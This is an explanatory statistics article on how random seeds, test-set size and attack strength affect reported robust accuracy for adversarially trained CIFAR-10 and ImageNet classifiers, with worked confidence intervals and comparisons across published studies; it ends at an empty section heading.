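# Random seeds, test-set size and the uncertainty of robust accuracy in adversarially trained image classifiers

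## What does a robust accuracy figure measure, and what could make it come out differently?

Adversarial training is a way of training image classifiers to label images correctly even when someone has altered them to fool the classifier. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example, and an ordinary classifier can mislabel one even when the alteration is too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many versions of adversarial training since 2017 and usually compare them by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack has altered each image within a fixed limit. The claimed gains are often one or two percentage points ("points" from here on), and many rest on a single trained model. Whether such a gain means anything depends on how much robust accuracy would vary by chance with the same method.

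### Robust accuracy and its usual setting

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, define robust accuracy as the fraction of test images on which the classifier predicts the correct class for every alteration in an allowed set. In symbols,

$$\text{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\}$$

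where $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ a test image, $y_i$ its true label, $n$ the number of test images and $\Delta$ the set of allowed alterations. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Robust accuracy is usually measured on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Its test set has 10,000 images, so one percentage point of accuracy corresponds to 100 images. The attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255. Attacks within this limit reduce the accuracy of a standard, undefended model from 94.78% on clean images to 0%.

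In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) into two parts. Natural error covers images that the model misclassifies even when they are unaltered. Boundary error covers images that it classifies correctly, but that are close enough to the border between two classes for an allowed alteration to move them across it. The CIFAR-10 model they released has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08% on the leaderboard, which corresponds to 1,508 natural errors and 3,184 boundary errors in 10,000 images.

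Researchers cannot compute robust accuracy exactly for networks of useful size, so they estimate it by running an attack on the test images. An image counts as an error if the attack finds an alteration that fools the network. A better attack might succeed on images where this one failed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

### PGD adversarial training and TRADES

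Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $L$ is the loss, which is large when the model gives the true label a low probability. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change to an image that makes the loss largest, and in the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep that largest loss low.

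For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss:

$$\delta^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{\Delta}\left(\delta^{(k)}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{(k)},\,y)\right)$$

At each step, the attack computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moves the value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and then brings any change that exceeds the limit back within it ($\Pi_\Delta$). The starting point $\delta^{(0)}$ is random. PGD adversarial training runs this attack on every training image each time the image is used. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) used ten PGD steps of 2/255 on batches of 128 images and updated the weights about 78,000 times.

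TRADES, the variant that Zhang and colleagues proposed, trains on the clean image and adds a penalty for the gap between the predictions on the clean and the attacked image:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=\text{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\text{KL}\left(f(x+\delta),f(x)\right)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. A larger $\beta$ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

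Both methods suffer from robust overfitting. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), robust error on the test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The common remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the saved weights that had the best robust accuracy during training, ideally measured on images outside the test set.

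### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

PGD needs informative gradients, and a model can lack them without being robust. This is called gradient masking, and it makes weak attacks overstate robust accuracy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a simple example. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD has no direction to follow. In one published CIFAR-10 model, almost every entry of the gradient vanished this way. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant made PGD work again without changing any of the network's decisions. The problem was widespread at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of the nine defences it examined from one machine-learning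 conference relied on a form of gradient masking.

Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, now the standard set of four attacks for published comparisons. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model thousands of times. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed on, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. When Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models, robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

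A weak attack can also reverse the ranking of two models. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, tested released models from two training methods, MART and RST. The MART model was slightly ahead under a 20-step PGD attack, at 63.49% against 63.17%, but behind under AutoAttack, at 56.74% against 60.13%. Error bars would not have revealed this, because they describe scatter, and repeating the weak attack gives nearly the same wrong answer each time. They are worth discussing only once the attack is strong enough.

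### One model or a training method?

Suppose a paper reports a robust accuracy of 52% for a new adversarial training method. A reader might use that figure to answer either of two questions.

Someone who downloads a model's weights wants to know how robust that particular model is. The weights are fixed, but the model's true robust accuracy, the figure it would reach on unlimited new images from the same distribution, is unknown. The measured figure differs from the true one because the test set is a finite sample, and this difference is the test-set sampling error.

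Someone who plans to use a training method wants to know how good it is. Here, a training method is the whole recipe except the seed, which is the number that fixes the random choices in training. A run is one complete training with one seed. Runs with different seeds produce different models, so the quantity of interest is the average robust accuracy over runs.

Write $A_s$ for the measured robust accuracy of the run with seed $s$, $R_s$ for its true robust accuracy, and $\mu$ for the average of $R_s$ over all seeds. Then

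$$A_s-\mu=(A_s-R_s)+(R_s-\mu)$$

A measured robust accuracy depends on which test images were sampled and which random seed was used in training. If the question is how robust one particular trained model is, only the test-set sampling error matters. If the question is how robust the training method's models are on average, the effect of the seed matters too, so the error bar must be wider when the evidence is a single run.

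A larger test set reduces the sampling error but not the variation between training runs. Training five more models improves the estimate of the method's robust accuracy, but adds no information about a model that has already been published. Much of the sampling error also remains, because all the runs are evaluated on the same test images. The standard summary of the spread between runs is the seed standard deviation, the standard deviation of robust accuracy over runs that differ only in seed, measured on one fixed test set.

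Most papers in this field support their claims about a method with one trained model. Gowal and colleagues trained two models for each setting, because they found adversarial training "a bit more noisy than regular training", and reported the one with the higher robust accuracy on separate validation images. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but it probably slightly overestimates the method's average robust accuracy.

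### Where the variation comes from

A robust accuracy figure could have come out differently for at least seven reasons:

- The initial weights are random numbers.
- The order of the data is random, because training shuffles the images into new batches.
- Augmentation is random. On CIFAR-10 it usually means shifting each image by a few pixels and mirroring some of them.
- PGD starts from a random point each time it attacks a training image.
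- Some operations on graphics processors add numbers in an order that varies, which changes the rounding.
- The test set is one finite sample of images.
- The attack that measures robust accuracy makes random choices of its own.

The first five affect the trained model, so they matter only for the method question, while the last two matter for both questions. A seed fixes the first four but need not fix the rounding, and tiny differences can grow over tens of thousands of updates, so two runs with the same seed may still produce different models. Early stopping is another source of chance variation. Gowal and colleagues chose which weights to keep using only 1,024 validation images, and a different sample might have favoured weights from another point in training.

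PGD's random start has no counterpart in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points would be. Two models can therefore be trained against equally hard attacks but on different altered images. Together, the sources of randomness in training commonly change robust accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, and in some set-ups the seed determines whether gradient masking appears.

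Randomness in the evaluating attack hardly changes the robust accuracy figure. AutoAttack draws random starting points, and Square Attack also makes random changes as it runs. Wu and colleagues evaluated each of eight adversarially trained models three times. Without the extra defence that their paper proposes, the reported spread of the AutoAttack figure was between 0.00 and 0.02 percentage points. For five of the eight models it was 0.01 points, which is one image in 10,000.

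The values in their table are probably standard deviations, although they are labelled "variance". A variance of 0.01 would mean a standard deviation of 0.1 points, or ten images. But the accompanying text gives the values in per cent, which suits a standard deviation, and an independent measurement also supports this reading. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on one CIFAR-10 model and obtained 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. Their models for three other settings, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, varied by at most 0.018 points. The variation is probably this small because an image has to survive all four attacks to count as robust, so only the few borderline images can change outcome between evaluations.

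The software version can change a model's measured accuracy. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues saw the same model's clean accuracy shift by up to 0.16 percentage points between versions, or eight of the 5,000 images they used.

### What a plus-or-minus sign can mean

Papers that do report uncertainty usually write it after a ± sign, but the sign has no fixed meaning. For example, five hypothetical runs of one method might have robust accuracies of 50.2, 50.5, 50.7, 50.9 and 51.2%, with a mean of 50.7%. All four lines below correctly describe these results.

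| After the sign | Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | square root of (sum of squared distances from the mean ÷ 4) | 50.7 ± 0.38 | how far a single run typically lands from the mean |
| Standard error | 0.38 ÷ √5 | 50.7 ± 0.17 | how far the mean of five runs typically lands from the long-run mean |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.78 × 0.17 | 50.7 ± 0.47 | an interval that would contain the long-run mean in 95% of such experiments |
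| Half the range | (51.2 − 50.2) ÷ 2 | 50.7 ± 0.50 | the distance from the middle to the best and worst run |

The factor is 2.78 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The more familiar 1.96 is for large samples and would make the interval too narrow here. As runs accumulate, the standard deviation settles near a fixed value, the standard error and the confidence interval shrink towards zero, and the range can grow but never shrink. Of the four, the standard error gives the smallest number after the ± sign.

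Gowal and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 50.80 ± 0.23% for ten runs of PGD adversarial training, without explaining the ± where the figure appears. If 0.23 is the standard deviation, a single run half a point above the mean is fairly unusual. If it is the standard error, the standard deviation is 0.23 × √10, or about 0.73 points, and such a run is ordinary. If it is half the width of a 95% confidence interval, the standard deviation is about 0.32 points. The first reading is the most natural, but the reader has to guess.

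Knowing what varied between measurements is just as important. Rice and colleagues report a final robust error of 51.4 ± 0.41% for CIFAR-10, averaged over the last five epochs (passes through the training data) rather than over seeds. In the RobustBench measurement, the trained model stayed the same and the attack's seed changed.

An uncertainty reported over several random seeds does not always measure variation between training runs. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, reports uncertainties over five seeds, but its models came already trained from RobustBench, and the seeds change only the subsample of data and the starting points of the attacks. One headline result is a rank correlation of 0.82 ± 0.03 between a quick screening score and AutoAttack's ordering of ten models. The ± 0.03 is the spread over the five seeds, while the 95% interval for the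 same correlation is 0.71 to 0.93. The paper also reports a gap of 23.5 ± 1.8 points between two measures of robustness, where ± 1.8 is the spread across the ten models.

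## How uncertain is one model's robust accuracy when it is tested on 10,000 images?

Readers can calculate the test-set sampling error for a single trained model from its robust accuracy and the number of test images, both of which almost every paper reports.

### The standard error and the 95% interval

If the model and the attack are fixed, the only source of chance is which images ended up in the test set. The model either classifies each image correctly under attack or doesn't. If the images are drawn independently from one distribution, it is correct on each with probability $p$, its true robust accuracy ($R_s$ in the earlier notation). Testing the model on $n$ images is then like tossing a biased coin $n$ times.

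Score each image 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. One score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent scores add up, so the number of surviving images has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing that number by $n$ gives the measured robust accuracy $\hat p$, and divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root is the standard error:

$$\text{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% on 10,000 images, the number of survivors has a standard deviation of 50 images, or 0.5 points. With this many images $\hat p$ follows a normal distribution closely, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Since $p$ is unknown, the usual interval has the measured value in its place:

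$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For the TRADES model with a robust accuracy of 53.08%, this gives an interval of 52.1% to 54.1%. The table shows the interval's half-width, in percentage points, for other cases.

| Test images | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 74% | Accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,024 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 512 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
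| 200 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50%, which is about where many adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models score. At 95%, a typical clean accuracy for an ordinary classifier, the error is less than half as large because nearly every image is classified correctly whichever sample is drawn. A one-point gain is therefore more than twice the half-width of the interval at 95% but only about equal to it at 50%, so intuitions from ordinary image classification are misleading here. The error changes little between 30% and 70%, so "about one point either way" is a fair rule for any robust accuracy in that range on 10,000 images.

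Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. At 50% robust accuracy, a 95% confidence interval of ±0.5 percentage points would need 38,416 images, nearly four times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

The formula slightly overstates the error on CIFAR-10, because the test set has exactly 1,000 images of each class, so easy classes can't be overrepresented. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy differs widely between classes. If the class accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points around an average of 50%, the half-width would be 0.93 points instead of 0.98.

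### Small samples and accuracies near zero

The simple, or Wald, interval relies on the normal approximation, which is poor for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results with known true accuracies. With 100 test items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They consider the simple interval appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of items.

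The standard-error formula also fails near 0% and 100%, whatever the sample size. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), CIFAR-10 models trained on a fast one-step attack had a robust accuracy of 0.00% under AutoAttack at the 8/255 limit. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the attack were certain to succeed on every image, including those not tested.

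The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error at each candidate value of $p$ instead of at the measured value. It contains every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from $\hat p$. Solving for the two ends, with $z=1.96$, gives

$$\frac{2n\hat p+z^2\pm z\sqrt{z^2+4n\hat p(1-\hat p)}}{2(n+z^2)}$$

If a model classifies none of the 10,000 images correctly under attack, the 95% Wilson interval for its robust accuracy runs from 0 to 0.038%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution instead of an approximation, runs from 0 to 0.037%. Its coverage almost always exceeds 95%, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), so it is safe but usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval for that reason.

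At ordinary robust accuracies, the simple formula and Wilson's give nearly the same interval. At 50% accuracy on 512 images, the half-width is 4.33 points with the simple formula and 4.31 with Wilson's.

All three intervals assume independent results. Testing five training runs on the same 10,000 images doesn't give 50,000 independent results, so pooling them in the formula would make the interval too narrow.

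### What the interval covers

If researchers drew many new test sets from the same distribution and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy against the attack they used. The interval accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling test images, so it leaves out the variation between seeds.

Using a stronger attack can change measured robust accuracy much more than drawing a new sample of test images would. For one training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, robust accuracy was 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack. This 8.88-point gap is about nine times the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for 10,000 images.

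Data from a slightly different source can have a similar effect. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set that followed the original as closely as they could. Clean accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points across a broad range of models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), one model's 95% interval was 96.6% to 97.3% on the original CIFAR-10 images and 90.1% to 92.6% on the new ones. Both intervals can be correct because they describe different distributions. Recht and colleagues doubt that years of tuning to the old test set caused the drop, since newer and more accurate models lost less. Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on such shifted test sets, so the order of models probably carries over better than the exact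 percentages.

### Testing on a few hundred images

Strong attacks are slow. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one graphics processor to run AutoAttack on a single CIFAR-10 model. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are too many for such an attack, so RobustBench uses a fixed random sample of 5,000. With that sample size, a robust accuracy of 38% has an interval of about 1.3 points either way.

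Many papers use far fewer images. When they draw a subset of $m$ images from a full set of $N$, the subset figure should land within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)}$$

of the full-set figure 95% of the time, where $p$ is now the full-set accuracy. The extra factor is there because the full set includes the subset.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) provide a useful check on sampling error in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Their defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an incoming image, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove both the noise and the attacker's alteration. Attacking DiffPure takes so much computation that they measured its robust accuracy on 512 random test images. They also tested the adversarially trained models used for comparison on the same 512 images and compared the results with RobustBench's figures for the full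 test set.

For the eleven CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit, robust accuracy on the subset minus that on the full set ranged from −0.10 to +3.01 points, with an average of +1.2. None of these gaps is surprising, since the formula gives a margin of ±4.1 points at an accuracy of 62%. Ten of the eleven models scored higher on the subset. They were all tested on the same subset images, so most would score too high if those images happened to be a little easy. With eleven independent samples, ten positive gaps would be odd.

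Nie and colleagues concluded that the subset was good enough because most gaps were below 1.5 points and the relative performance of the methods stayed the same. The gap was below 1.5 points for 16 of the 25 models they checked across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The relative performance did change slightly, because two neighbouring pairs among the eleven models swapped places. In one pair, the models scored 60.75% and 60.04% on the full set, but 61.72% and 62.11% on the subset.

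DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.64 ± 0.39% with one network architecture, measured on a fixed set of 512 images. Because the set was fixed, the ± 0.39 can't include the error from sampling the images, which is ten times as large, at ± 3.9 points.

The test subsets in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) were less representative. The paper studies classifiers that average their predictions over many noisy copies of an image. It measures accuracy without an attack, but the sampling arithmetic is the same. It compares three approaches at four noise levels, with three seeds each. All twelve averages were lower on the subsets than on the full CIFAR-10 test set, by 0.6 to 2.0 points with 500 images and by 1.8 to 6.6 points with 200. The largest gap, between 70.6% on 200 images and 77.2% on all 10,000, was slightly more than the formula's margin of 5.8 points. The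 standard deviation over seeds was only 1.0 point on those 200 images. It didn't reflect the sampling error because every seed was tested on the same hard images.

They also noticed that the released code for an earlier smoothing method used 500 test images, although its paper reports using the full test set. A reader who relied on the paper would calculate an interval about 4.5 times too narrow.

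Two evaluations of the same model sometimes differ in both the attack and the sample of test images. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reported a robust accuracy of 57.2% for one model under a 100-step attack. An outside evaluator then restarted the attack 1,000 times on 1,000 of the test images and got 52.9%. If those images were a random subset, sampling alone could shift the second result by 2.9 points in either direction. The restarts probably lowered the accuracy, but the reduction could be anywhere from 1.4 to 7.2 points.

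Some 2026 papers still use small test sets. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on 1,024 images per model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images and a lighter version of AutoAttack, and reports figures about half a point above RobustBench's. The lighter attack probably explains some of the difference, but using only 2,500 images could by itself move a figure by up to 1.7 points. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) ranks models on sets of 513 to 686 images, selected so that every model in the group classified them all correctly before the attack. This excludes all natural errors, so the results wouldn't be comparable with ordinary robust accuracy even without sampling error.

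Whether a few hundred images are enough depends on the size of the effect. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) uses 510 CIFAR-10 images, on which a better attack cut one defence's accuracy from a previously reported 54.90% to 6.08%. Sampling error could not plausibly explain a drop that large. The same paper uses only 100 ImageNet images, where the half-width can reach 9.8 points. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion-based defence, reports gains of 3.16 and 1.79 points over the previous best method of its kind. On a test set as small as DiffPure's, these gains would be smaller than the uncertainty of a single accuracy figure.

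### Does the error cancel when everyone uses the same images?

Papers usually claim that a method makes classifiers more robust in general, and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are only a sample of the evidence for that. Sampling error therefore matters even though nearly all CIFAR-10 papers report results on the same images. It can be ignored if the question is only which model scores higher on those particular images.

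Using the same test set as other papers does not reduce the sampling error in a single model's robust accuracy. A model measured at 50.8% on 10,000 images may well have a true robust accuracy below 50%.

When two models are compared on the same test images, part of the sampling error cancels, because images that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that the predictions of image classifiers are highly similar. An unusually easy test set therefore raises both models' accuracies and distorts the difference between them less.

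The DiffPure check gives a rough idea of how much error remains when models are tested on the same images. The eleven gaps had a standard deviation of 1.1 points around their average, while the expected standard error for one model on 512 images is 2.1 points. Sharing images removed about half of the error, but what remained was enough to reverse the order of two pairs. Calculating the remaining error exactly for two models requires the number of images on which their results differ.

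Sampling error doesn't cancel when two accuracy figures come from different images. If two papers use different sets of 512 images and their models both score about 50%, the difference between the scores is uncertain by 6.1 points either way.

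## How far does robust accuracy move when only the seed changes?

Measuring the seed standard deviation means training the same method several times, which takes a lot of computing time. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) gives timings for PGD adversarial training on one graphics processor. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 81 seconds for a small network (ResNet-18) and 575 seconds for a larger one (WRN-34-10). At the paper's 200 epochs, a run takes about 4.5 hours for the small network and 32 hours for the large one, so ten runs of the large one would take nearly two weeks. This is probably why most available measurements come from a handful of runs.

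### Repeated runs of the same method

Gowal and colleagues (2020) ran PGD adversarial training ten times on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, a 28-layer network with 36 million weights. Robust accuracy was 50.80 ± 0.23%, and 58.41 ± 0.25% with 500,000 additional training images. They measured it on all 10,000 test images with a mixture of two AutoAttack components and MultiTargeted, another gradient attack. On two models with public AutoAttack results, this mixture gave robust accuracies only 0.04 and 0.06 points lower than AutoAttack did, so the two evaluations are comparable.

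In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained the same architecture ten times with TRADES and got 54.44 ± 0.39%. They tested each network with a running average of its weights over recent updates (weight averaging) instead of its latest weights.

Wu, Wang and Chen trained five ResNet-18 models with PGD adversarial training and measured robust accuracies of 52.80, 52.28, 52.74, 52.55 and 52.63% under a 100-step PGD attack. They also report each run of their own method, ADR, which trains on softened labels instead of treating one class as certain.

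In *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) also list five runs for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They deliberately used an unbalanced training set, with ten times as many images in the most common class as in the rarest. Their method trains a network partly to imitate another network that learned from a balanced subset.

Two further sources are harder to compare with these. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, trained with four seeds, but their method, SNAP, adds a layer of random noise to the network, and they attacked only the first 1,000 test images. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports AutoAttack results over three seeds for methods that train on a one-step attack. In ten of its settings, at perturbation limits of 2/255, 4/255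 and 10/255, robust accuracy did not collapse to 0%.

| Source | Architecture | Data | Training method | Attack | Runs | Mean (%) | Spread (points) | Meaning of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | PGD | AutoAttack components + MultiTargeted | 10 | 50.80 | 0.23 | unstated |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 + 500,000 images | PGD | AutoAttack components + MultiTargeted | 10 | 58.41 | 0.25 | unstated |
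| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | TRADES, weight averaging | AutoAttack + MultiTargeted | 10 | 54.44 | 0.39 | unstated |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | PGD | PGD, 100 steps | 5 | 52.60 | 0.20 | standard deviation |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | PGD with ADR | PGD, 100 steps | 5 | 54.91 | 0.14 | standard deviation |
| Cho and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet-18 | unbalanced CIFAR-100 | PGD with self-distillation | PGD, 20 steps | 5 | 22.31 | 0.16 | standard deviation |
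| Patil and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | PGD with SNAP | PGD, 100 steps, 1,000 images | 4 | 43.1 | 0.61 | standard deviation |
| Patil and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | FreeAdv (a cheaper method) with SNAP | PGD, 100 steps, 1,000 images | 4 | 39.2 | 0.74 | standard deviation |
| *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, 2025 | WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | one-step attack, ten settings | AutoAttack | 3 each | 22.5 to 76.1 | 0.12 to 0.89 | unstated |

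Three of these spreads differ slightly from the published ones. Wu and colleagues report 0.182 and 0.128, calculated by dividing by the number of runs. Dividing by one less, as is usual for a sample, gives 0.20 and 0.14. The runs listed for Cho and colleagues give 0.16 instead of the published 0.15.

The ten-run studies that don't define their spreads most likely report standard deviations too. If the spreads were standard errors, the seed standard deviation of the 2021 runs would be 1.23 points, several times that of the individually listed runs. Gowal and colleagues also cite the 0.39 as a sign of "relatively low variance", an odd description if the standard deviation were 1.23 points. The rest of this section treats all spreads of unstated type as standard deviations.

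Repeated runs on ImageNet are hard to find. Patil and colleagues needed about 63 hours on four processors to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet with SNAP, and 98 hours to train a ResNet-101. They repeated their CIFAR-10 runs but report a single ImageNet result for each network. The CIFAR-10 spreads may not apply to ImageNet, because the images, the networks and usually the number of test images are different.

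Training against a different kind of attack gives spreads of similar size. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), the attacker can change only a few pixels but can change them a lot. Four methods, each trained with three seeds, had spreads of 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 points. These numbers are labelled standard deviations in the text but variances in the table caption. If the caption is right, the standard deviations are 0.4 to 0.8 points.

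### How well do a few runs pin down the spread?

A standard deviation from a few runs is itself very uncertain. Suppose that the robust accuracies of different runs follow a normal distribution with true standard deviation $\sigma$, and that $k$ runs give an estimate $s$. Then $(k-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, and the 95% interval for the true value is

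$$s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\ \le\ \sigma\ \le\ s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where $\chi^2_q$ is the value that the distribution stays below with probability $q$. For ten runs, the two values are 19.0 and 2.70, so the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.8 times the estimate.

| Runs | True standard deviation ÷ estimate (95% interval) | If the estimate is 0.25 points |
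|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 0.11 to 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.13 to 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.15 to 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.91 to 1.1 | 0.23 to 0.28 |

The intervals are lopsided because a few runs can easily give similar results by chance. A small spread over three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a method is stable. Estimating the standard deviation to within about 10% takes around 200 runs, and nobody is likely to do that many in adversarial training.

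The ten one-step settings could all be equally noisy, even though their spreads range from 0.12 to 0.89 points. The root mean square of these spreads is 0.51. If every setting had a true standard deviation of 0.51, then with three runs each, the smallest of the ten estimates would be expected at around 0.16 and the largest at around 0.87, which is close to the observed range.

Five runs per method are too few to support Wu and colleagues' inference that ADR is more stable than the baseline. They base it on the lower standard deviation of ADR's robust accuracy, 0.128 against 0.182. With five runs each, one standard deviation would have to be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and here the ratio is 1.4. For clean accuracy, ADR has the higher standard deviation, 0.180 against 0.079.

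Even the two ten-run studies of CIFAR-10 without extra data don't clearly differ in how much robust accuracy varies between runs. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 0.16 to 0.42 points for the 2020 runs and 0.27 to 0.71 points for the 2021 runs. The larger standard deviation is 1.7 times the smaller, and with ten runs each, the ratio would have to reach 2.0 to show a clear difference.

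Across the studies, the six settings in the table that use multi-step training without SNAP have a pooled standard deviation of 0.27 points, with each setting weighted by its number of runs minus one. This is only a rough working figure for tests on 10,000 images, because the true spreads may differ between settings.

### How far apart are the best and worst runs?

If robust accuracy is normally distributed across seeds, the best of ten runs is expected to lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the worst equally far below it, a gap of about 3.1 standard deviations. The expected gap is 1.13 standard deviations for two runs, 1.69 for three and 2.33 for five.

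With ten runs, a standard deviation of 0.23 points corresponds to an expected gap of 0.7 points between the best and worst runs, and a standard deviation of 0.39 points corresponds to a gap of 1.2 points. In nine out of ten sets of ten runs, the gap falls between 1.9 and 4.5 standard deviations.

The individually listed runs spread about as widely as the formula predicts. Wu and colleagues' five baseline runs span 0.52 points (expected 0.47), their ADR runs span 0.40 (expected 0.33), and Cho and colleagues' runs span 0.40 (expected 0.37).

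The rough figure of 0.27 implies that two single runs of the same method typically differ by 0.3 points. About one pair in twenty would differ by more than 0.75 points from the change of seed alone.

Reporting the best of five runs instead of the mean raises the result by 1.16 standard deviations on average, or 0.3 points using the rough figure for the standard deviation. In the ADR paper, the clean accuracies in the main results match those of the first of five runs for both the baseline and ADR. For both methods, that run also had the highest robust accuracy under PGD, 0.20 and 0.22 points above the average. This may well be chance, and because the gain was nearly the same for both methods, the difference between them hardly changed.

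Keeping the better of two models, as Gowal and colleagues usually did in 2020, has a smaller effect. Even if they could always identify the better model from the validation images, choosing it would raise the expected robust accuracy by only 0.56 standard deviations, or about 0.13 points.

### Is ordinary training less noisy?

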